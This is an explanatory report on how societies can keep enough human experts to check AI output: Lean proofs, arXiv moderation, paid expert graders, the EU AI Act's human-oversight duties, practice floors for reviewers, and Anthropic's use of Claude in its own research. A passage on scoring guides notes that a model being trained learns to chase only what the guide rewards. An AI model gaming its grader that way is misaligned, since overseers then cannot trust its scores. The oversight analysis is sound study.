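Yang–Mills is an unusually hard case, but every computer-checked proof depends on somebody reading the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers and says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean with its usual type of whole number has included zero, and the statement is then false:

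0³ + 0³ = 0³

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but no one can prove it, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it may be easy to prove.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it does, though OpenAI never said so. One paper settles a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI has also retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

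Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom Math used dozens of AI agents to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof was the work of some 100 mathematicians and filled about 15,000 pages, while the Lean version took 24 days to produce and is 43.1 million lines long. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project found a problem in a published argument and had to use a different route.

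The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked those definitions, and thinks the proof in Axiom's code is the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a definition of the wrong group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But the proof is a less reliable check than having someone who knows the groups read the definitions.

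Checking a proof thus takes far fewer expert hours than it used to. At 400 lines an hour, a person could read the 5,600 lines in 14 hours, though dense mathematics would take longer. Nobody could read all 43.1 million. The reader still has to know the subject, and some checks also need expensive machines. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

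### Laboratory science has no proof checker

Biologists have to check results by experiment, not just on a computer. If an AI system predicts that a compound slows a tumour's growth, a laboratory has to make the compound, treat some animals and not others, wait for months, and repeat the work if the result looks odd. AI can speed up the planning and analysis, but the animals still take as long to respond. When two attempts give different results, someone has to work out whether the prediction was wrong or a technician stored the compound badly.

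*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories that choose, carry out and analyse experiments within a defined area. King's group built two of the first robot scientists, Adam for yeast genetics and Eve for drug discovery. He expects machines to automate more and more of the scientific method but warns that they could also automate error. For now, he thinks people are better at understanding how experiments behave in practice and at choosing questions that are important, not just tractable.

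Laboratory students are therefore likely to keep their hands-on practice for longer than students of theory. Mathematicians are losing more of the practice, but proof checkers reduce their need for expert checking. Some fields have neither advantage. In quantum gravity, which tries to reconcile gravity with quantum theory, AI can take over the calculations, but testing the answers would require machines far beyond present technology, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). Researchers say they have already used Astra to work out a new proposal. A proof checker could show that the proposal is consistent, but for now only physicists can judge whether it is worth believing. A shortage of experts would do the most damage to knowledge in fields like this, although a mistake there harms fewer people than one in medicine.

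### More papers than moderators can handle

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to roughly double, then roughly doubled again in two. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and volunteer moderators. In theoretical high-energy physics, submissions grew by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which growth never exceeded 8%.

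Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its procedures and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi (2026) objects that the time its volunteers have now determines how much science enters the record. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so one mistaken rejection can use up half a researcher's monthly allowance. The objection is fair in the case of a productive scientist with good results, but the limit also gives authors a reason to choose their best work, and so to do some of the checking themselves, when they know the work best. SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, had already turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

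Moderators decide whether a paper is suitable for posting, and peer reviewers judge whether it is right. Conferences have found it easier to recruit reviewers than area chairs, who supervise them. As submissions surged in 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR more than doubled its reviewers but added only 31.9% more area chairs. Gan and Gan point out that 2025 was the first year ICLR required authors to review in return for submitting, and that the rule did not apply to area chairs. They found the same pattern at NeurIPS, another large conference.

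A conference can require its authors to review papers, but it cannot create people with years of experience in settling disagreements between reviewers. Submissions have grown partly because AI research has become popular, so these figures show the effect of rapid growth in a field, whatever the cause. AI would produce the same bottleneck if it multiplied papers and no more senior people were trained.

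### Whether students can learn from results that AI produces

Many physicists regard long calculations as a rite of passage that builds intuition and judgment, according to Huxiu. A student who spends three weeks looking for a lost factor of two learns which steps tend to go wrong and what a wrong answer looks like. In *The Invariants of Physics Research*, the physicist Georgescu (2026) names four lasting elements of research: "deep craft", free play, social interaction and the search for questions. She argues that all four depend on experience, community and time, and that the process of seeking understanding matters as much as the result. If she is right, a student who starts from a finished answer misses part of what a doctorate is for.

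The alternative is to give students AI results, of which there are plenty, to explain, formalise and extend. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that goes further than his own paper. He thinks he might need an afternoon to check the calculations, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach. He asks whether some broader theory makes the approach obvious and what else the techniques could prove. Each of these questions could occupy a doctoral student for a year, and the student would know from the start that the original result was true.

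Students could do similar work by checking AI results. A student could compare the Lean definition of one of the sporadic groups in Axiom's proof with the literature and write up any differences. This would teach the student a good deal about the group and fill a gap in the checking. Graduate researchers at Yale have already done something comparable by auditing physics benchmarks. Some physicists also told Kagan-Kans that AI might let them calculate less and return to more conceptual ways of working. A thought experiment, for example, needs little calculation but a good sense of what matters.

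Mathematics undergraduates have long learned by proving theorems that others proved centuries ago. Doctoral students could learn the same way from problems AI has already solved, if they attempted each problem before looking at the AI's solution. But a doctorate has also been a job, in which students produced new results that their supervisors could publish and use to win grants. Repeating recent AI work brings in neither papers nor grants, so universities and funders would have to pay for it as education, as they do for lectures.

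Formalising results has the same problem, because AI agents can do it much faster than students. Explaining results and finding uses for them may stay valuable to other researchers for longer, but AI is improving at these tasks too. It is therefore uncertain how long any of this work can pay for a student's training, even if it trains them well.

The disagreement is mostly about how people learn, and so far researchers have offered only their own experience as evidence. Shen and Tamkin's hour-long coding experiment suggests that how students use AI matters more than whether they use it. A longer trial could randomly assign new doctoral students to two groups. One group would attempt problems unaided for a year before seeing AI solutions, while the other would explain and extend AI solutions from the start. Both would then look for planted errors in new papers without using AI. The trial would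 need students from many departments, since a single department may admit only a few in each field. It would also need a separate measure of whether students choose good problems, which Sous considers the hardest part of physics.

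## The market for experts who grade and train AI

AI companies hire lawyers, doctors, programmers and scientists to produce material for training and testing new models. They often pay $100 an hour or more, as Malone reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026). This money goes to people who can already check difficult work, while universities and law firms have trouble paying people who are still learning to do it.

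A doctor may write the reply she would give a patient, for a model to imitate. A programmer may compare two versions of a program and mark the better one. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the people who do this work, reports that early versions of ChatGPT learned from such ratings. Contractors rated the chatbot's replies, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and that model then rewarded the chatbot for replies with high predicted ratings.

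Scientists often write tests for AI. AITraining.jobs' advertisement *Geophysics Expert* offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing problems based on real data from mineral exploration. Other specialists help build simulated workplaces. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, bought the startup Deeptune in July 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise.

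### From a contract to a training signal

Suppose a lawyer writes a problem in which the model has to tell the buyer of payroll software which change to the contract to ask for first. The contract limits the supplier's liability to $50,000, and a definition several pages earlier brings data breaches under that limit. A leak of 3,000 employees' bank details could cost far more. The lawyer then drafts a scoring guide.

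| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Notices that the limit covers data breaches | 4 |
| Proposes wording that takes them out of the limit | 3 |
| Offers a fallback if the supplier refuses | 2 |
| Names the law that governs the contract | 1 |
| Cites a case or clause that does not exist | −5 |

The model answers the problem four times. The first answer identifies the data breaches, proposes new wording and names the governing law, which earns 8 points. The second omits the new wording and gets 5. The third only names the law and gets 1. The fourth names the law and offers a fallback but cites a made-up case, and gets −2. The average is 3. A common training method subtracts that average from each score, giving +5, +2, −2 and −5, then adjusts the model to make answers like the first two more likely and answers like the other two less likely.

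Another AI model can use the guide to score the answers, so the lawyer doesn't have to. A guide that takes four hours to write at $141 an hour costs $564, or less than six cents per answer if the company uses it on 10,000 answers. But an answer gets no credit for pointing out that the supplier is a shell company with no assets, because the lawyer didn't think to include that in the guide, and the model being trained learns to look for what the guide includes.

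### Who sells the work and who buys it

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build large AI models, and its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that by the end of October Mercor was earning at a rate of $3 billion a year.

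Handshake, which began as a job site for students, increased its revenue from AI training within a year from an annual rate of at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion, The Information reports. Surge AI already had more than $1 billion in annual revenue in mid-2025, compared with Scale AI's $870 million in 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Turing, another intermediary, is recruiting American doctors for AI training.

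Customers can leave quickly. Mercor lost Meta's business after a security breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves the leading AI developers and turned further towards businesses and governments, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026).

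Pay depends heavily on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates each platform advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

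Pay varies partly because platforms recruit in different countries. Individual advertisements offer higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. In Garicano's example, a law firm bills at least $400 an hour for a first-year associate, but the associate receives only part of it.

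Advertised rates overstate what people earn if much of their time is unpaid. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, American data workers complain of low wages, unpaid training and waiting for work. The report covers data work in general, so conditions may be better for specialists such as cardiologists.

Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Judging by Mercor's revenue, most of them probably earn little. The Chinese journalist 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that about two-thirds of that revenue goes to contractors. Their share for the first half of 2026 is about $410 million, or $82 for each of five million people. At $100 an hour, that would pay about 4,000 people to work full time for those six months.

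The market is also small next to the professions it draws on. Josh Bersin's *Handshake Acquires Uplimit* puts it at over $7 billion. If half goes to experts at $100 an hour, it would pay for the equivalent of about 17,500 full-time workers across all fields, fewer than half the number of radiologists in the United States. Few hospitals or law firms are therefore likely to lose many people to it, though a small specialty could.

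### How often experts agree, and how often they are wrong

OpenAI's GDPval test has more than 1,000 tasks, such as filing a tax return for a fictitious person, from 44 occupations. The experts who helped create the tasks averaged 14 years of experience, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. OpenAI reported in 2025 that two experts judging the same pair of results agreed about 71% of the time.

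If each pair has one better result, and experts make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time:

0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71

A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, at three times the cost. But some of the disagreement between experts may not be error, since two good lawyers can prefer different memos for sound reasons. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the experts have all learned.

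Experts also struggle with questions that have a single right answer. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field gave the intended answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards.

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems that experts submitted. It found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The organisers may have contributed to this by generally accepting a question only if the leading models failed it, because a model will nearly always fail a question whose official answer is wrong.

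This effect gets stronger as models improve, even if experts make no more mistakes than before. Suppose experts write 1,000 problems and get 50 of the answers wrong. A model that solves half of the 950 sound problems fails the other 475 and appears to fail the 50 faulty ones, so about 10% of the problems that pass the filter are faulty. If the model solves 90% of the sound problems, only 95 of them pass the filter along with the same 50 faulty ones, so 34% are faulty.

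### The codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues argue that experts who do this work are selling the judgment that will replace them, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". In their model, the stock of recorded knowledge grows in two ways:

growth in recorded knowledge = research + β · (hours of expert judgment)

β is the capture rate, the share of what experts do that digital systems record in a usable form. If a senior lawyer corrects an associate's draft in conversation, β is close to zero. If the lawyer writes a scoring guide for Mercor, it is much higher, because the recording is what the customer pays for. Ordinary checking can have the same effect when a company logs its reviewers' corrections and trains on them. The record is also easy to resell. Surge offers ready-made datasets that distil thousands of hours of expert reasoning, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*.

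Experts as a group might earn more if they all refused to train AI, but one expert's refusal changes almost nothing. Suppose an AI company needs 50 patent lawyers and 5,000 are qualified. If one turns the work down, that lawyer loses the fee, another does the work, and the model learns the same thing. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. The lawyers could in principle organise, but they would need to include lawyers in other countries.

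The curse lowers the price of expert judgment before it affects experts' ability to judge. A lawyer who has written a guide still knows how to read a contract, and in the model, selling judgment doesn't reduce the stock of human experience. A shortage of checkers could follow if lower pay discouraged people from entering or staying in the profession while clients still needed them. This would happen if AI models learned the common cases well enough to lower fees but still failed on rare ones. If they also learned the rare cases, fees would fall, but so would the need for checkers.

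It is uncertain how far the recording has gone. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 AI benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in American occupations, or about 5%. The benchmarks include tasks from five of seven legal occupations but only 12 of 89 in the map's main healthcare group. These figures understate what models have learned, because the map counts only public tests that models have not yet mastered, and AI companies keep most of their training data private. Mercor also has a financial interest in reporting gaps, since it sells the work that would fill them.

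### Whether grading keeps experts in practice

Checkers need to be able to find the flaw in a plausible answer, and experts who write problems have to remember which cases people tend to get wrong. Grading should therefore exercise expertise more than watching a reliable tool does. Catalini and colleagues leave this effect out of their equation for human experience, in which hours spent judging add nothing to the stock of experience.

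However, practice teaches less when nobody tells people whether they were right. Weapons designers used to compare their predictions with the results of test explosions, but a lawyer who ranks two contract memos seldom learns which one would have protected the client. The workers in the union report also describe time pressure and unclear evaluation standards, which make careful judgment harder.

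Some engineers at Meta didn't regard the work as good practice. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes an open revolt in a unit of 6,500 people after the company drafted elite engineers to label data. They may have objected to losing status or interesting projects, so the revolt is weak evidence of what labelling did to their skills. A platform could measure the effect on skills by giving new graders a test with planted errors, repeating it with new cases a year later, and comparing their results with those of similar professionals who had done no grading.

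### Novices, graduate students and the effect of pay

The market mostly hires people whom others have trained. Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, says that models have become so good that "the generalists are no longer needed", according to Refound's *Garrett Lord*. A platform has even less reason than a law firm to train a novice, because its contractors can work for a rival the next day. This is an extreme form of the problem Becker described.

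Graduate students are a partial exception, because they sell their knowledge while they are still learning. In 2025 Handshake paid $60 to $100 an hour, compared with $23 for a teaching assistantship, according to TBPN Digest's *Handshake CEO Garrett Lord* (2025). Ten hours a week at $60 for 40 weeks brings in $24,000, which could keep someone in a doctoral programme that has lost its funding. But those hours could replace teaching, and marking undergraduates' work gives teaching assistants supervised practice at finding errors.

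Grading pay is a weak incentive for someone who hasn't started training. A student who enters an American law school in 2027 will graduate in 2030 and won't have 14 years' experience until 2044. By then the platforms may be hiring for something else or have closed. Handshake's AI business grew from almost nothing in about a year, and it could shrink as fast. A student who has heard of the codifier's curse has a further reason to discount today's rates. If grading pay does attract students to a specialty, applications might rise where that pay rises, but the effect would be hard to separate from that of ordinary salaries, which matter far more to most students.

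The pay quickly draws in people who are already qualified. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people who do the work in the evenings after full-time jobs, and graduates with advanced degrees who can't find posts. For some of them the work may prevent a complete break from their field, but it doesn't give the graduates a senior colleague to learn from.

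### When AI does the grading

Companies have a strong reason to replace graders. A lawyer might take 20 minutes to check an answer to the payroll problem by hand. Checking 10,000 answers would take about 3,330 hours and cost $470,000 at $141 an hour. If the lawyer instead writes the guide in four hours, has a model apply it, and checks 100 of the model's scores, the job takes about 37 hours and costs about $5,300. The company would need about 90 such problems to employ lawyers for as many hours as before. But few companies would have paid $470,000 to grade one problem, so cheaper grading also makes many new problems worth writing.

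AI graders are close to human ones on some work. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time in 2025, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. Catalini and colleagues' model includes a large penalty for blind spots that a grader shares with the AI it grades, though they don't estimate its size. AI's record at finding errors is mixed. Claude's reviewers missed 19 faults in the Bun rewrite, while Astra found errors that leading physicists had made in their own problems.

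Demand is therefore likely to move from scoring answers to writing scoring guides, investigating disputed scores and finding cases that the guides omit. This work takes fewer hours per problem but requires more experience. Mercor has told investors that the companies building large models, which now provide 91% of its revenue, will provide less than a third by 2030. It also expects demand from other businesses, which would pay to test AI agents against their own rules.

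A forecast in a fundraising document deserves some suspicion, but such a shift would change who has a reason to train graders. Knowing how one bank approves loans is worth more to that bank than to its rivals, so by Becker's reasoning the bank can afford to teach it. The bank would still need to find people who already understood lending.

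## The EU AI Act: a duty of human oversight and the people to carry it out

A European bank that uses AI to score loan applicants will soon be legally required to find people who understand lending to oversee it. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, along with many uses of AI in hiring, education, medicine and public administration. The Act requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk system, and it divides responsibility for this between the system's maker and the organisation that uses it.

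### Duties of the maker and the user

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers, which the Act calls providers, to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its results correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely.

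The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks and how independently it acts, so the Act does not always require a person to approve each result before it takes effect. For some systems, a person might only monitor the results and step in when something looks wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Of the four conditions for a real sign-off, the two articles cover skill and authority, partly cover information, and cover time only if "support" includes it.

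A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm it separately. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. The second person adds little if the same blurred photographs mislead them both. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are among the most obvious users of such systems.

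### When the duties apply

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the new dates.

| High-risk system | Start of the duties |
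|---|---|
| Used in a listed area, such as credit scoring or recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date, with no significant design change since | None |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The exemption for older systems depends on when the maker sold the first unit of a model. On this wording, a private hospital could buy a model in 2029 that was first sold in 2027, and Article 26 would not apply unless the maker had significantly changed the design. Since no organisation has to comply yet, there is no record of how strictly regulators interpret "necessary competence".

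### How an organisation could prove competence

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work. The Omnibus also weakened a related duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU legislators thought that a stricter duty would burden smaller companies. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

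A European standard on human oversight should give makers more detailed instructions. The draft, which the German standards body DIN published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers testing for automation bias, training material for overseers, reviewing who is assigned to oversight, and the competence of people who check biometric matches. For other systems, the maker's instructions would state what competence overseers need, according to VDE, a German technical association. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may help a hospital less than it helps the hospital's supplier.

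The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. The guidelines could explain what evidence of competence a regulator will accept.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to assess oversight. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. Researchers could also observe overseers at work and test whether they detect and correct faulty results. Checklists are cheap but don't show that oversight works. Tests can show this, but they need specialists, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest using tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that, without concrete standards, organisations could present almost any arrangement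 as compliant.

### A hospital that has to name overseers

Suppose a hospital buys a newly released AI tool in 2029 that marks suspected growths during colonoscopies. The August 2028 date applies to AI safety components in medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*. The Commission may limit Article 14 for such products if medical device law already protects patients at least as well, but it has no such power over Article 26. The hospital names its ten endoscopists as overseers and prepares its files.

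| Duty | What the hospital can put on file | What would show that the oversight works |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Licences and years of experience | How many growths the doctors find without the tool |
| Training | Certificates from the maker's course | Whether they notice growths that the tool misses |
| Authority | A policy that doctors may overrule the tool | How often they overrule it, and how often they are right |
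| Support | A named contact for technical problems | Whether they have enough time for each examination |
| Monitoring | Six months of logs | Regular comparison of the tool's results with laboratory findings |

The doctors could lose skill while everything in the middle column stayed the same. If their unaided detection rate fell as much as the Polish doctors' did, for whatever reason, and the tool was out of service for 200 examinations, they would find adenomas in about 45 patients instead of 57. The decline would not appear in the logs, because the tool that generates them records nothing when it is off.

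A strict regulator could still argue that the hospital was breaking the law. Under Article 14, overseers should notice unexpected performance and be free not to use the system. Doctors who cannot find growths by themselves will not notice when the tool starts missing them, and have no good alternative to it. The necessary competence therefore arguably includes the skill to find growths unaided. But neither article explicitly requires the hospital to measure that skill, so the regulator might never learn that it had declined.

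The hospital also controls some of the causes of automation bias, such as how many examinations a doctor must do in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on makers and does not adequately address design and context as causes. Article 14 requires makers to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but awareness may not help much, because in earlier research training did not prevent it.

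### Ben Green's objection and the replies

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that oversight rules can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. The policies rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes, but in the research people often followed bad advice and often made decisions worse when they overruled an algorithm. Officials can still use the promise of human review to justify buying a flawed system. If the system then harms someone, the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

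*Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, describes an insulin pump that proposes a wrong dose because a device fault has distorted a blood reading. In the example, the patient is harmed because no doctor supervised the dose. But a doctor who saw only the false reading and the dose calculated from it would probably have approved the dose. To catch the mistake, the doctor would have needed a second blood test or some reason to doubt the first.

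Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. Tests of the kind that Langer and colleagues describe could supply the evidence about oversight.

The AI Act avoids part of Green's problem, because a maker can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer. Human involvement has "no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to draft Commission guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Makers must also meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management. However, human oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for the risks that remain after makers have met these requirements. Overseers are therefore left with the errors that the maker could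 not prevent, some of which will be hard for anyone to see.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, giving a more precise answer about when review helps. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of the experiments used simple systems from before today's language models, and that the results varied widely.

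If the same pattern holds for current AI, human review will improve fewer decisions as AI gets better and people practise less. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 test on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% and doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who could not search the internet or consult colleagues, so the test understates what they could do at work. But a doctor who really was that far behind would usually be wrong to overrule the system.

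A reviewer can still help by finding information that the system lacks. A caseworker who phones a benefits applicant may learn that a large payment on their bank statement was a loan from a relative. The caseworker needs time and the authority to reopen the case, but does not need to be better than the AI at judging the original form.

Whether weak oversight does harm also depends on what would happen without it. If an agency would otherwise run the same system with nobody checking, even a poor reviewer may catch some mistakes, and Green's argument is weak. His argument is strong if the agency could justify the system only by promising human review, because people are then subject to a system that the agency would not otherwise have used. Outsiders often cannot tell which case they are looking at.

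### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

In a statement published by his office on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK plans to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Keeping control requires people who stay competent at work that machines normally do. Some older industries address this with a practice floor, a rule requiring a minimum amount of recent hands-on work to keep a licence or role.

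Gan and Gan describe two American examples, the rules for reactor operators and for airline pilots. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, which is 56 to 60 hours, or about 11% of full-time work. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to normal duty. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot may serve on a type of aircraft only after making at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

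The reactor rules are the better model for people who check AI, because practising abnormal events directly trains the ability to diagnose failures. A pilot who has made three landings has recently handled the aircraft, but may no longer be able to diagnose a failure. How much practice is enough remains uncertain for both professions.

### Whether AI reviewers could have a practice floor

A reactor shift counts as practice because operators run the plant during it, but a radiologist could spend a year approving AI reports without interpreting a scan unaided. A minimum practice requirement for radiologists would have to count scans they interpret before seeing the AI's answer. At four minutes each, 100 scans a quarter would take less than seven hours, or just over 1% of full-time work. The radiologist could then look at the AI's answer, so patients would still benefit from the tool.

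Ordinary cases would not provide enough practice with rare problems. If a disease appears in one scan in 500, a radiologist who interprets 100 a quarter will see it about once every 15 months. Hospitals would need to add selected rare cases to radiologists' practice, much as reactor operators rehearse emergencies.

Annual tests would be harder to copy, because examiners need cases with known answers. A hospital can use old scans for which later tests settled the diagnosis, and a benefits agency can use applications that a court has ruled on. A law firm that advises on unusual contracts may have no such cases. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors could easily score from 42% to 78% on a test with 30 faulty cases. If 20 equally good reviewers each took such a test with different cases, their combined score would probably fall between 56% and 64%. A regulator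 could therefore use Gan and Gan's sensitivity test to judge an organisation more reliably than an individual.

Reactor operators, pilots and doctors hold personal licences that a regulator can suspend, but most recruiters, loan officers and benefits caseworkers do not. Their employers would have to enforce a practice floor, and would have a reason to make the tests easy. The EU could still introduce practice floors without licensing these workers, because Article 26 already makes employers responsible for their competence.

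AI tools also change much more often than reactors. Langer and colleagues ask whether organisations should repeat their tests after each update, which could become expensive. A minimum standard for working without AI would need fewer revisions than a standard for using a particular tool, because a doctor's ability to interpret a scan alone doesn't depend on which tool the hospital buys.

A floor also preserves only the skill people already have. Reactor operators must be licensed before the shift requirement applies to them, and reading 100 scans a quarter would not turn someone who had never learned radiology into a competent reviewer. Hospitals would still need to train new radiologists, though trainees could practise on some of the cases the floor reserves for people.

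Practice floors are easiest to justify where people must take over immediately if the AI fails. A hospital can't postpone an emergency scan until its software works again, so it needs radiologists who can read one unaided. A bank can usually delay a loan decision for a few days, so it may get more from testing its AI system thoroughly and keeping a few experienced lenders in practice than from imposing a floor on every employee who approves loans.

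## AI developers: AI-based oversight or slower automation

AI developers use their own models to build the next ones and to research whether those will be safe. If too few people can judge that research, a mistake in it could pass into every later model. Most of the evidence in this section concerns Anthropic, because it has published detailed figures on how much of this work its model Claude does.

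### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to an Infobae report on the company's securities filing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more cautious figure for May, when Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into the main codebase. That figure excludes scripts and experimental code, which Anthropic's leaders include when they estimate 90% or more. It also counts lines as Claude's only if the company's tracking can trace them to Claude.

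Neither figure measures who did the thinking. If an engineer spends a morning working out how to fix a fault and Claude then types the 200 lines, Claude is counted as having written all of the code. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure, which counts lines of code, almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

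Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure how much of the company's research AI does. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the finest level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. In August about 26% of the work was at that level, up from less than 1% in February, and none was fully autonomous.

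An AI grader may overstate or understate its own role, and grades from the researchers who do the tasks would help show which. The rise may also look steeper than the underlying change, because if many tasks were just below the second-highest level in February, a small improvement could have moved them all up to it.

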